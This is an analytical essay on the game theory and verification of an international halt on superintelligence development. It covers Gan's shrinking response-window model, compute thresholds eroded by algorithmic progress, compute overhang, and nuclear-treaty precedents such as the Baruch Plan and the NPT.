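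Alex Bollfrass, who worked on nuclear abolition at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, disputed the size of the reward. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, argued that a handful of bombs can destroy cities but is poor at defeating armies, and that wars end when armies lose. Bollfrass also thought that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material, and that countries willing to disarm would first have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation. Inspectors could also look for more than plutonium, because a government that wanted to rearm within weeks would need guards for the material and trained staff who kept in practice.

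In *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, Sagan (2009) took Schelling's worry more seriously but thought that disarmament would also strengthen enforcement. Today's leaders can hope that their large arsenals will deter a new nuclear state such as North Korea. Without those arsenals, every major power would fear even a few hidden bombs and be readier to respond with sanctions or conventional force, though each would still be tempted to leave enforcement to others. Sagan added that former nuclear powers would deter each other from rearming, because each would expect the others to follow if it rushed to build bombs. Michael Quinlan, whom Sagan quotes, thought it imprudent to count on governments being that far-sighted. Sagan replied that a world with many nuclear arsenals relies on their wisdom at least as much.

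The nuclear powers have never disarmed together, so nobody knows whether Schelling or Sagan is right. Their arguments also apply unevenly to AI. Bollfrass's point about the limits of a few bombs would not reassure anyone who expects superintelligence to overcome every army. But Schelling's cheat has most of what it needs on the first day of disarmament, while an AI cheat would have to do years of forbidden research undetected. Mutual deterrence is also riskier with AI, because rivals that resume the race bring back the danger that the treaty was meant to prevent, while nuclear rearmament restores the old balance.

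### An example with ten states

An example with invented numbers shows how the two goods combine. Ten identical states each choose whether to comply or race. Every racer adds an independent 20% risk of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with 0. If there is no catastrophe, one racer wins, with each equally likely to win. The winner gets 2, the other racers get 0, and each state that complied gets 0.2. If all ten comply, each gets 1.

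Suppose that m other states are racing. A state that joins them expects

0.8^(m+1) × 2/(m + 1)

and a state that complies expects 0.2 × 0.8^m, or 1 if m is 0.

| Other states racing | Payoff from racing | Payoff from complying | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

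With these numbers, the reward for racing is about twelve times as large when nobody else is racing as when four others are. A diplomat could persuade one of five racers to stop with a small inducement, but would need a very large one to persuade the last remaining racer. Left to themselves, the states would settle with seven or eight of them racing and around an 80% chance of catastrophe.

Competition for the prize is enough to produce this pattern. Even if racing carried no risk of catastrophe, the gain would rise from 0.2 with four other racers to 0.8 with one and 1 with none.

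The shared danger has the opposite effect, because a state has more to lose by defecting when more of the others comply. A fifth racer lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 41% to 33%, while a lone defector lowers it from 100% to 80%. If racing is dangerous enough, this larger loss outweighs the benefit of having no competition. When each racer adds a risk of more than about 36%, the reward for racing alone is smaller than the reward for joining one other racer. When each adds more than 50%, racing alone is worse than complying, and the lines cross as they do in Schelling's diagram of visible weapons.

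Even then, universal compliance can break down. If each racer adds a 60% risk, a state loses 0.2 by racing alone. But once one state is racing, a second gains 0.08 by joining in, because restraint can no longer secure it the payoff of 1 and racing gives it a small chance of winning. A state does better to comply whatever the others do only when each racer adds a risk of more than 80%. Yudkowsky and Soares think the true risk is in that range, but a treaty would need the leaders of every capable state to think so too.

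The value of winning matters as much. At a 20% risk, racing alone yields more than joining one other racer only if winning is worth more than 1.75, and more than complying only if winning is worth more than 1.25.

### When the others can stop a defector

In the table, the nine compliers do nothing to stop the tenth state from racing. Suppose instead that they have a probability q of stopping it, and that a stopped state gets 0. A lone defector then expects 1.6 × (1 − q), which is less than the payoff of 1 from complying when q is above 37.5%.

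No single complier has to be likely to stop the defector. If each of the nine has an independent 6% chance of doing so, their combined chance is 1 − 0.94⁹, or 43%, which is enough to make cheating a loss on average. A large coalition can therefore remove the reward for defecting that its own restraint creates.

The margin is thin, though. If two of the nine leave enforcement to the others, the combined chance of stopping a defector falls to 35% and cheating becomes worthwhile again. The nine chances may also not be independent. If all nine governments rely on the same satellite images, a defector that fools one of them fools them all, and their combined chance could be as low as 6%. A milder penalty would also raise the chance needed for deterrence. A state that loses its secret data centre but otherwise carries on might end with 0.5 rather than 0, and the others would then need a 55% chance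 of stopping it.

Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition's intelligence agencies combine chip records with data on power consumption, surprise inspections and reports from whistle-blowers. These methods could catch different mistakes, which would make the chances of detection more nearly independent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom announcing that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival, and backing this with force if necessary. They think that even a leader who didn't believe in the danger would hesitate to test such a coalition. That leader would have much less to fear if half of those countries were racing to build superintelligence themselves.

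The reward for defecting also depends on how the others comply. Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of using tamper-resistant chips. In the first, the chips only report their activity, so a state that catches a rival cheating can start its own forbidden work at once. In the second, the chips block forbidden work. This makes cheating harder, but a state that bypassed the controls could pull ahead while its rivals' chips still held them back. Aarne and Petrie think this could make the second arrangement less stable, especially if a software flaw let that state unlock many chips quickly.

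### What changes the reward

Several things make defection more rewarding when everyone else complies:

- The frontier, meaning the most capable AI that anyone has, stays where it is. A defector that starts behind has a fixed target to reach, and one that starts level gains a lead with every advance.
- Nobody else is competing for supremacy, so a defector that succeeds doesn't have to share the odds.
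- The defector faces only the danger from its own project.

Other things make it less rewarding:

- A defector that starts behind has no moving leader to copy. The spread of methods from the leading developer to those behind, known as diffusion, provides most of the follower's early progress in Gan's illustrative calibration, and it fades as the follower closes in on a leader that has stopped.
- Monitoring can concentrate on one suspect. Intelligence agencies that would otherwise be watching ten racing states can study the few sites that the treaty's inspectors haven't accounted for.
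- Suppliers can cut the defector off. Scher and colleagues propose export controls on AI chips and on the materials and equipment for making them. These work best when every major supplier has joined, because a single one outside the treaty could fill the gap.
- The defector bears the risk alone. Tan's cancellation effect no longer applies, because under a halt that everyone else is keeping, the catastrophe would not happen without the defector.

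Most of the second list applies better to weak states than to strong ones. A laggard needs foreign chips and someone to copy. The United States and China each have their own researchers and a large stock of chips, and could resist pressure that would stop a smaller country.

In the example, Aarne and Petrie's condition for compliance applies to a lone defector if the chance of not being stopped replaces the chance of winning the race. If winning is worth 2, the reckless government that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which estimates the risk at 5%, would comply only if it thought the others had at least a 47% chance of stopping it. If winning were worth 5, it would have to put that chance at 79% or more.

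Schelling's fear is therefore justified where a government expects to control what it builds, values supremacy well above a secure peace, and can hide its work or withstand the response. Sagan's answer holds where leaders are frightened of the technology itself, or where complying states can find a secret project early and will act together against it. Both could be true of the same treaty. As more states joined, the halt could become very hard for a small country to break, while the United States and China still had the most to gain from cheating and would be the hardest to stop.

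## How the time to answer a breach shrinks during a halt

A coalition can stop a defector only within the response window, the time between the start of a breach and the point at which answering it no longer restores the balance. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this window for two AI powers that have paused. In the model, the window shrinks even if both keep their word, because they go on adding compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity for training and running AI.

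### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month.

Suppose that diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress when the leader halts. At an unchanged speed, the follower would catch up in six months. But when it has closed half the gap, diffusion contributes only half as much, and the follower moves at 60% of its original speed. Near the end it relies on its own research and moves at 20%. The whole catch-up takes

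(L/s) × ln(1/(1 − s))

months, where L is the original lead in months and s is diffusion's share of the follower's progress. With a lead of 6 and a share of 0.8, the answer is about 12.

Gan worked backwards from two judgements by the AI Futures Project, the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up, and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. The full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, gives 81%. In the simpler version above, a four-month lead would imply 94% and an eight-month lead 58%. Nobody has measured the share directly.

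If both powers pause, the gap between them stays the same. In Gan's example, though, each country's compute keeps doubling every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so quadrupling compute only doubles its speed, which means the speed at which each country could do research doubles every year. The later a follower starts cheating, the faster it closes the same gap. It takes 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it waits one year, and 5.74 months if it waits two.

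A treaty that gives inspectors a fixed deadline for finding breaches would gradually stop working. A one-year deadline is just about adequate on the first day of the halt. A follower that begins cheating a year into the halt needs only 8.61 months, so inspectors who found the breach in the tenth month would meet the deadline but still be too late.

### How much monitoring a treaty can afford

Gan then asks whether two governments would choose to keep such a treaty going. Each values survival at 1 and sole control over the most advanced AI at 4, and expects half of that control under a treaty or in an open race. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. After development costs, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma: mutual compliance (C) is worth 2.5, an unanswered breach (T) 3.2, a mutual race (R) 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances (S)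 0.6.

If the rival finds the breach in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries get R. The threat to restart is credible because R is higher than S. With a chance q of discovery in time, a cheat expects

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2

and complying is at least as good, at 2.5, when q is 32% or more.

The chance of discovery depends on how intensively inspectors look and how long they have. If they find ongoing breaches at an average rate of m per month, their chance of finding one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). That chance reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383. At the start of the pause, when w is 12, this requires a rate of 0.032 per month, at which inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breach. If the window halves, the rate has to double to keep the same chance.

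Each country must also pay for monitoring, at a cost Gan sets at 27 × m. The treaty is worth C − R, or 1.5, more to each country than a race, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that rate, inspectors need 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months to have a 32% chance of discovering a breach. Gan calls this the critical window. Once the follower can catch up in less time, monitoring it closely enough to deter a breach costs more than the treaty is worth. In the example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause.

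| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Slowest average time to find a breach that still deters (months) | Value of complying after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

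This is a low standard of deterrence for a treaty on superintelligence. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Gan's condition assumes that governments share the payoffs in the model and calculate correctly. If one doesn't, the treaty has little protection. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10% with a 12-month window, inspectors would need a detection rate of 0.19 a month, about three and a half times what either country will pay for. The two governments would accept that much monitoring only if it cost less than a third of Gan's figure.

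### What moves the date

The date is very sensitive to the inputs. The table shows when cooperation stops being worthwhile if one of them changes.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never worthwhile |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
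| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never worthwhile |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The model stops applying at month 31.8. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, so it would end before a cheat starting any later could catch up.

Safety research makes the treaty more valuable. If both countries commit to the leader's level of safety research and inspectors verify it, complying becomes safer, while cheating remains as dangerous as before. Gan's simulations suggest that this would cut the risk under a full 36-month pause by about a third. In the example, that lowers the risk from 10% to 6.8% and raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. The catch-up time doesn't change, but each country will now pay more for monitoring and has less to gain from cheating,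 so the critical window falls to 5.44 months.

Rivals closer in strength have less time to answer a breach. A follower with the leader's compute relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes, and it makes up a six-month deficit in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make a treaty between these two possible, at least at first. If the rivals also have equal capability, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once, and the outcome depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, no affordable amount of monitoring would deter cheating.

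The main example may assume too weak a follower. Gan's follower does as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States has about ten times China's compute before the deal, according to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 critique by the research organisation Forethought. If China used its compute as productively as the United States, Gan's figures for closer rivals would put the last worthwhile date between month 2.5 and month 8.

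Another assumption, that a follower wins once it passes the paused leader, makes the example too pessimistic. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. A follower's breakout therefore works only if it can use its temporary lead, for example by attacking while ahead. The model also covers only one round of decisions at a time. Governments that expected to renew the treaty many times would have more to lose by breaking it.

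Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and calls the dates conditional boundaries rather than estimates of how long a treaty would last. The dates also change with the assumed risk of catastrophe. But in every variation, each window that is open at the start is shorter two years later. This is a serious problem for Plan A, whose signatories would keep building data centres during a pause meant to last five years.

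For equal rivals with a decisive lead of 12 months, Gan's formula gives a window of 3.9 months to answer a breach after a two-year halt. If compute kept growing at the same rate, the formula would give 16 days after five years and about half a day after ten. Compute would have to grow a millionfold in ten years, which is hard to imagine under any treaty. If compute stopped growing, the window in the model would stop shrinking too.

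### Better algorithms over decades

Gan's two countries stop all research that makes AI more capable, so only compute changes the time to answer a breach. In practice, better algorithms also shorten it, as more chips do. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), both kinds of progress require a monitoring system to cover a growing amount of compute, or a very large amount from the start.

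Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level, which compounds to a factor of about 59,000 over ten years. A result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, the level at which their proposed ban begins, would then take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Their draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. A cluster of that size would need two years to produce the result today, but only about 18 minutes ten years later. To have the same assurance as on the first day, inspectors would by then have to monitor anything larger than about 1/3,700 of one H100.

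If restrictions on research instead slowed the trend to a factor of 1.2 a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 6 over ten years, and the 16 chips would need four months. After 25 years the factor would reach about 100, and the same chips could do the job in about a week.

Cheaper hardware adds to this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that computing performance per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.3 a year, or roughly 14 over ten years. Even if algorithms improved by a factor of only 1.2 a year, training a given capability would cost about 1/85 as much after ten years.

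The historical rate may also be too low. In a December 2025 post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argued that the compute needed to match existing capabilities might fall by a factor of as much as 60 a year. At that rate, a little over a year from now, a training run below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold could match the results of a run that is banned today, so a treaty with fixed thresholds would soon fail to catch it.

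Under the draft treaty, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Each council member has a veto, so the United States or China could block a reduction that the other thought essential. Inspectors would see the results of the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows, which would give them some warning of gradual progress but might give them none of a sudden advance.

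### Whether limits on compute would slow research

Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a limit on compute might by itself slow algorithmic progress. Studies from 2025 differ on how much.

Barnett, who helped write MIRI's draft treaty, listed 36 innovations behind the leading open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one. Researchers limited to eight H100s, half of what the draft treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored, could have developed about half of the innovations. A quarter needed hardly any computation, although some of those needed many chips at once. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

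These estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the true requirements may have been higher. The estimated requirements are also rising by a factor of about 2.5 a year for innovations that needed substantial computation. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to economise and might have managed with fewer.

An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much each contributed to efficiency. Together with others reported in the literature, these innovations accounted for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

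Most of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and from better balancing model size against the amount of training data. Both changes help large models more than small ones. On a logarithmic scale, they account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute.

A gain of less than 100 times in eleven years is less than 1.6 times a year. If small projects continued at that pace, ten years of progress would bring a gain of less than 70 times instead of 59,000, which would make a long treaty far easier to monitor. But the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results for large models are extrapolations. The draft treaty's thresholds allow runs far larger than any in the experiments.

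Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) take a position between the two in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. In small models, innovations that help at every scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times, while those that depend on large amounts of compute made the models worse. They conclude that hardware restrictions could slow progress, especially the largest advances, but wouldn't stop it.

Barnett counts innovations equally, while Gundlach and colleagues weight them by their effect, so both could be right. The half of the innovations that needed few chips may have contributed only a small part of the total gain. The transformer is the hardest case for anyone relying on compute limits, because Barnett's catalogue shows that its inventors tested it on eight older chips with less than a tenth of the power of one H100. A strict cap would have delayed its full benefits without preventing its discovery.

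Someone working in secret with few chips might still struggle to recognise such a discovery. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency in a tiny training run and improves it a thousandfold in a huge one. Researchers would have to test it at many scales to learn this.

Two theoretical papers consider what would happen if compute grew more slowly or not at all. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them, so capabilities eventually stagnate if compute stops growing. But it also raises the possibility that researchers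 found algorithms that favour large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. Under a halt, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work on small computers.

The evidence therefore supports limiting compute to slow a secret project, but gives little reason to rely on such limits for decades. These studies all describe a period when compute was plentiful and research was legal.

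### What it costs to keep the window open

In Gan's model, freezing the stock of chips would stop the time to answer a breach from shrinking. The draft treaty lets the Executive Council cap annual production at enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth. Scher and colleagues don't make the cap compulsory, because more chips would let more people use existing AI. If governments could not monitor chip factories, they could ban production altogether, and the stock would run down within years as chips wore out.

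Destroying the existing chips and chip factories would delay a breakout the most. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what a breakout requires, which would give others plenty of time to notice. But the world would lose its existing AI services, and Scher and colleagues doubt the extra time is worth that loss, because they expect inspectors to be able to track chips and check how owners use them. Their argument weakens the longer the treaty lasts, since better algorithms would let smaller, less visible groups of chips do the same work.

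Restrictions on research address that problem, but they are harder to verify and affect ordinary life more. The draft would ban funding, teaching or publishing the most dangerous work. The ban would cover new training algorithms, methods for training across many scattered sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Manufacturers use the same processes to make phone chips, so banning improvements to those processes could hold back other electronics too.

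The number of people officials would need to watch depends on how much AI expertise they treat as a risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that 70,000 people attend the main conferences, but millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort, but are less confident that agencies would find work on a new approach to AI, which might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

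Slowing diffusion would also add time, though less of it. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate at which the leader's methods spread lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Better security at AI companies could slow diffusion somewhat without a research ban, but methods the leader has already published would stay available.

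No single measure is enough for a halt of several decades, because algorithms can still improve if only the chip stock is frozen, and compute can still grow if only research is banned. Combining the two could preserve enough time to answer a breach for much longer, but governments would have to enforce both throughout the halt against companies and scientists with strong reasons to object.

### Compute overhang

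A treaty that lets compute grow during a halt makes its own failure more dangerous, because the unused computing capacity that builds up, called compute overhang, allows very fast progress if the halt ends. Forethought compares Plan A's data centres to dry tinder because the plan pauses software while its signatories build up enormous amounts of hardware.

In that scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI improvement, driven by AI systems doing AI research, about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, the improvement would therefore be about 25 times as fast as it would have been without a deal, and a transition that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If the deal failed in 2040, the improvement would be about 600 times as fast, and the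 same transition would take less than a day.

Plan A also creates a software overhang. Companies may keep inventing algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A defector could start using all the prohibited algorithms at once, and more companies and countries could do this as they acquired enough compute. Each government would have to fear that such a project could win within days, and might therefore break the treaty first.

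The planners propose letting each side destroy or switch off the other's data centres after a breach. Forethought doubts that inspectors could detect a breach fast enough, since a delay of several days might be fatal. It also doubts that a government would then be willing to destroy so much of the world's computing capacity, including its own.

How much an overhang matters depends on the danger without a treaty. If racing to superintelligence would almost certainly cause extinction, making the process a hundred times faster adds little to the risk. But compute shortages might have kept progress slow and the risk near 10% without a treaty. Forethought argues that in that case, a failed treaty could leave the world much worse off than no treaty.

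An overhang is less threatening if the halt ends by agreement. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that after a one-year pause, a company could repeat its original research programme at the original speed with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. But companies would have to choose to go slowly, and a government that had just discovered a rival's secret project would probably not let them.

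*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, an online essay, looks for precedents for this kind of overhang and finds none. That is only weakly reassuring, because the worry applies to technologies whose development stops while their main input keeps improving, and such cases are rare. A halt might also reduce the overhang, because companies buy many of their chips to train better models and might buy fewer if they couldn't train them. Gan's models take the growth of compute as given, so they leave this effect out.

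For a gradual slowdown, Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly, which is the opposite of Plan A. Governments could add chips later if they needed to, but would find it very hard to dismantle data centres that much of the economy had come to depend on. The main drawback is that adding compute is probably a safer route to capable AI than improving software, because developers can use large models that reason in readable text. Improved software would also leak to secret projects more easily than chips would.

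## Enforcement by one dominant power

Someone must enforce limits on chips and research for as long as a halt lasts. One candidate is a dominant state, or hegemon, strong enough to enforce the treaty largely alone. Hegemonic stability theory holds that the international system is most stable when it has such a state.

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the world economy collapsed between the world wars partly because no country was leading it. Britain had become too weak to lead, and the United States was strong enough but unwilling. The political scientist Robert Gilpin applied the idea to international order in general. He thought Britain and then the United States had held that order together. After 1945, for example, the United States supported a stable currency system and alliances that protected many other countries.

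A dominant power enforces a treaty alone because it gains enough to cover the cost by itself. Suppose a treaty is worth 40 to the world, enforcing it costs 10, and each state's benefit is proportional to its share of world power. A state with half the world's power gains 20, so it would rather pay the whole cost than lose the treaty. Ten equal states would gain 4 each, and none of them would pay alone. In this example, a state needs more than a quarter of the world's power before it will enforce the treaty by itself.

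A single enforcer also can't leave the job to others. In the earlier ten-state example, two of the nine complying states did so, which made cheating worthwhile again. But the theory fits AI imperfectly. If superintelligence would kill everyone, a small country gains as much from stopping it as a large one does, so even small countries should be willing to contribute. However, they lack the ability to find and stop a secret project abroad.

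### What the enforcer would do

The United States is the obvious candidate to enforce a treaty, with about ten times China's compute in the AI Futures Project's scenario. It could refuse chips to states outside the treaty, cut violators off from trade and finance, and as a last resort bomb a forbidden data centre. Its intelligence agencies could also do much of the work of locating existing chips. Scher and colleagues describe several methods for locating them.

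The dominant power could also reward states that comply, for example with access to safe AI systems running in monitored data centres that it could switch off. In the ten-state example, deterrence required a 37.5% chance of stopping a lone defector. If access to safe AI raised the value of complying from 1 to 1.3, a 19% chance would be enough.

A dominant power's enforcement tools would work much better against a small country than against China. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing apparently harmless research (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Enforcement by one power might therefore make third countries comply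 while leaving the most capable rival free to cheat.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, and it offered to place the technology under international control. In March a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with J. Robert Oppenheimer leading its consultants, finished a plan for an international authority that would own the most dangerous materials and plants. In June Bernard Baruch, the American representative, took an amended version to the United Nations that added punishments no country could veto.

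The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have required other countries to accept intrusive inspections first, in return for a promise that the United States would give up its own bombs later, as the essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* (2026) points out. Andrei Gromyko replied within days with a Soviet plan to ban the weapons first. The talks had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

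Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the Baruch Plan's failure had more than enough causes. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946, American officials had given up whatever hope they had for the plan.

The failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, suggests that a technological monopoly is not enough to establish an enforceable treaty. The American nuclear monopoly gave Soviet leaders a reason to distrust the offer and to build their own bomb. A dominant AI power would meet the same suspicion if it inspected everyone else's data centres while keeping the most chips for itself.

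Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing too much from a single case, and most of the differences they list between AI and nuclear weapons make AI harder to control. Private companies lead AI development, the technology is already in use around the world, and its supply chain is harder to police without disrupting industry. Additional nuclear weapons also add little strategic value once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

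### Keeping the bomb from spreading

Nonproliferation worked better after the American monopoly ended. According to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), both superpowers began sharing nuclear technology with their allies in the 1950s, then worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which places safeguards on such sharing.

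The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968. It recognises five nuclear powers, which promise to pursue disarmament, while the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s President Kennedy had warned that the number of nuclear states would increase vastly within a decade. Stafford and Trager (2022) note in *The IAEA Solution* that about 40 countries can now build the bomb, but only nine have done so.

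American pressure explains part of this record. *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin 2015) describes a seventy-year American effort against nuclear proliferation that combined treaties, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action, and that targeted friends as well as enemies. According to Bell and colleagues (2023), the United States coerced or persuaded West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan into giving up their nuclear programmes. Gavin thinks the United States pursued this policy to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action, the kind of self-interest that hegemonic stability theory relies on.

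The United States also made exceptions. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but "will now set that aside for the time being". Hal Brands quotes the remark in Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews of this research. A dominant power enforcing an AI halt might be just as lenient towards an ally it needed for something else.

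*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that enforcing nonproliferation took two superpowers. Most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied voluntarily, so the United States and the Soviet Union had to coerce only the few that did not. Colluding let them share the burden and kept each from exploiting the other's restraint. Their early experience with newly nuclear allies, such as France and China, had made both more eager to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

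Leopoldo Nuti, another contributor to the forum, disputes the motive. He thinks the superpowers began to cooperate because the Soviet Union had become able to strike the United States, which made both want a stable Europe, and that Moscow worried more about West Germany than about China. On either account, the best historical example of successful enforcement involved two rivals working together.

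North Korea shows how a weak state can escape enforcement by a dominant power. It joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, despite American sanctions and offers of aid. The treaty survived because one more small nuclear arsenal does not undo everyone else's restraint. A halt on superintelligence might not survive a single such defection. It would be a disaster if nine of 40 capable states built superintelligence, although the same proportion of nuclear states is a good result for the NPT.

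The NPT is now under strain. Its members meet every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes the conference president, Do Hung Viet, calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime", and reports that the United States had insisted on mentioning Iran's nuclear programme. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on improving the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

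The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) remains in force with 191 members, but Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, found that governments still voice strong support for it while doing little to follow through. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) blames growing competition between the great powers for eroding the system. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations blames the Trump administration for dismantling the American-led order that made other states feel safe without nuclear weapons. Because great-power cooperation and the American-led order have weakened at the same time, we can't tell from the treaty's current trouble which one it depended on more.

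### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager think the promise of civilian nuclear technology also mattered. In a preliminary draft, they ask whether a leader in AI could make a similar bargain with a laggard.

In the model, two states do research in a series of rounds. Each discovery has some chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both return to racing permanently.

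In the worked example, research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per round and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. A discovery is worth 0.9 per round to the leader if only the leader has it, and 0.45 per round to each state if it is shared. Reaching transformative AI first raises a state's payoff by 1 per round afterwards, and losing lowers it by 4. The table shows which states keep the bargain at each gap.

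| Leader's advantage | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | breaks the deal | would keep it | race |
| 2 discoveries | keeps it | keeps it | no race |
| 3 or more | would keep it | breaks the deal | race |

A deal in which the leader shares its discoveries and the laggard gives up the race works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of overtaking the leader to give up. When the laggard is three behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

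Higher stakes can help prevent a race. If losing lowers a player's payoff by 1 instead of 4, no gap between the leader and the laggard prevents one, because the leader has too little to fear from a race to share anything. When the benefits of ordinary discoveries are small enough, a laggard that is far behind gives up anyway, so any sufficiently large gap prevents a race.

Cash is sometimes a worse reward than technology for a laggard that stays out of the race. If the leader pays cash, the gap grows until the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume racing before then. The leader foresees that too, so the deal can collapse from the start. Sharing technology can avoid this by keeping the laggard close enough to threaten a race. In some cases, the bargain holds even when the leader can't observe the laggard's research, because secret research is expensive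 and an accident would expose it.

In the model, the leader keeps developing AI while the laggard stops. In the worked example, each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative, and the leader reaches transformative AI after 25 rounds on average. Under a halt, the leader would also stop, so it would have no new frontier discoveries to share. It could offer uses of existing AI instead, and remote access would be easier to withdraw than technical knowledge.

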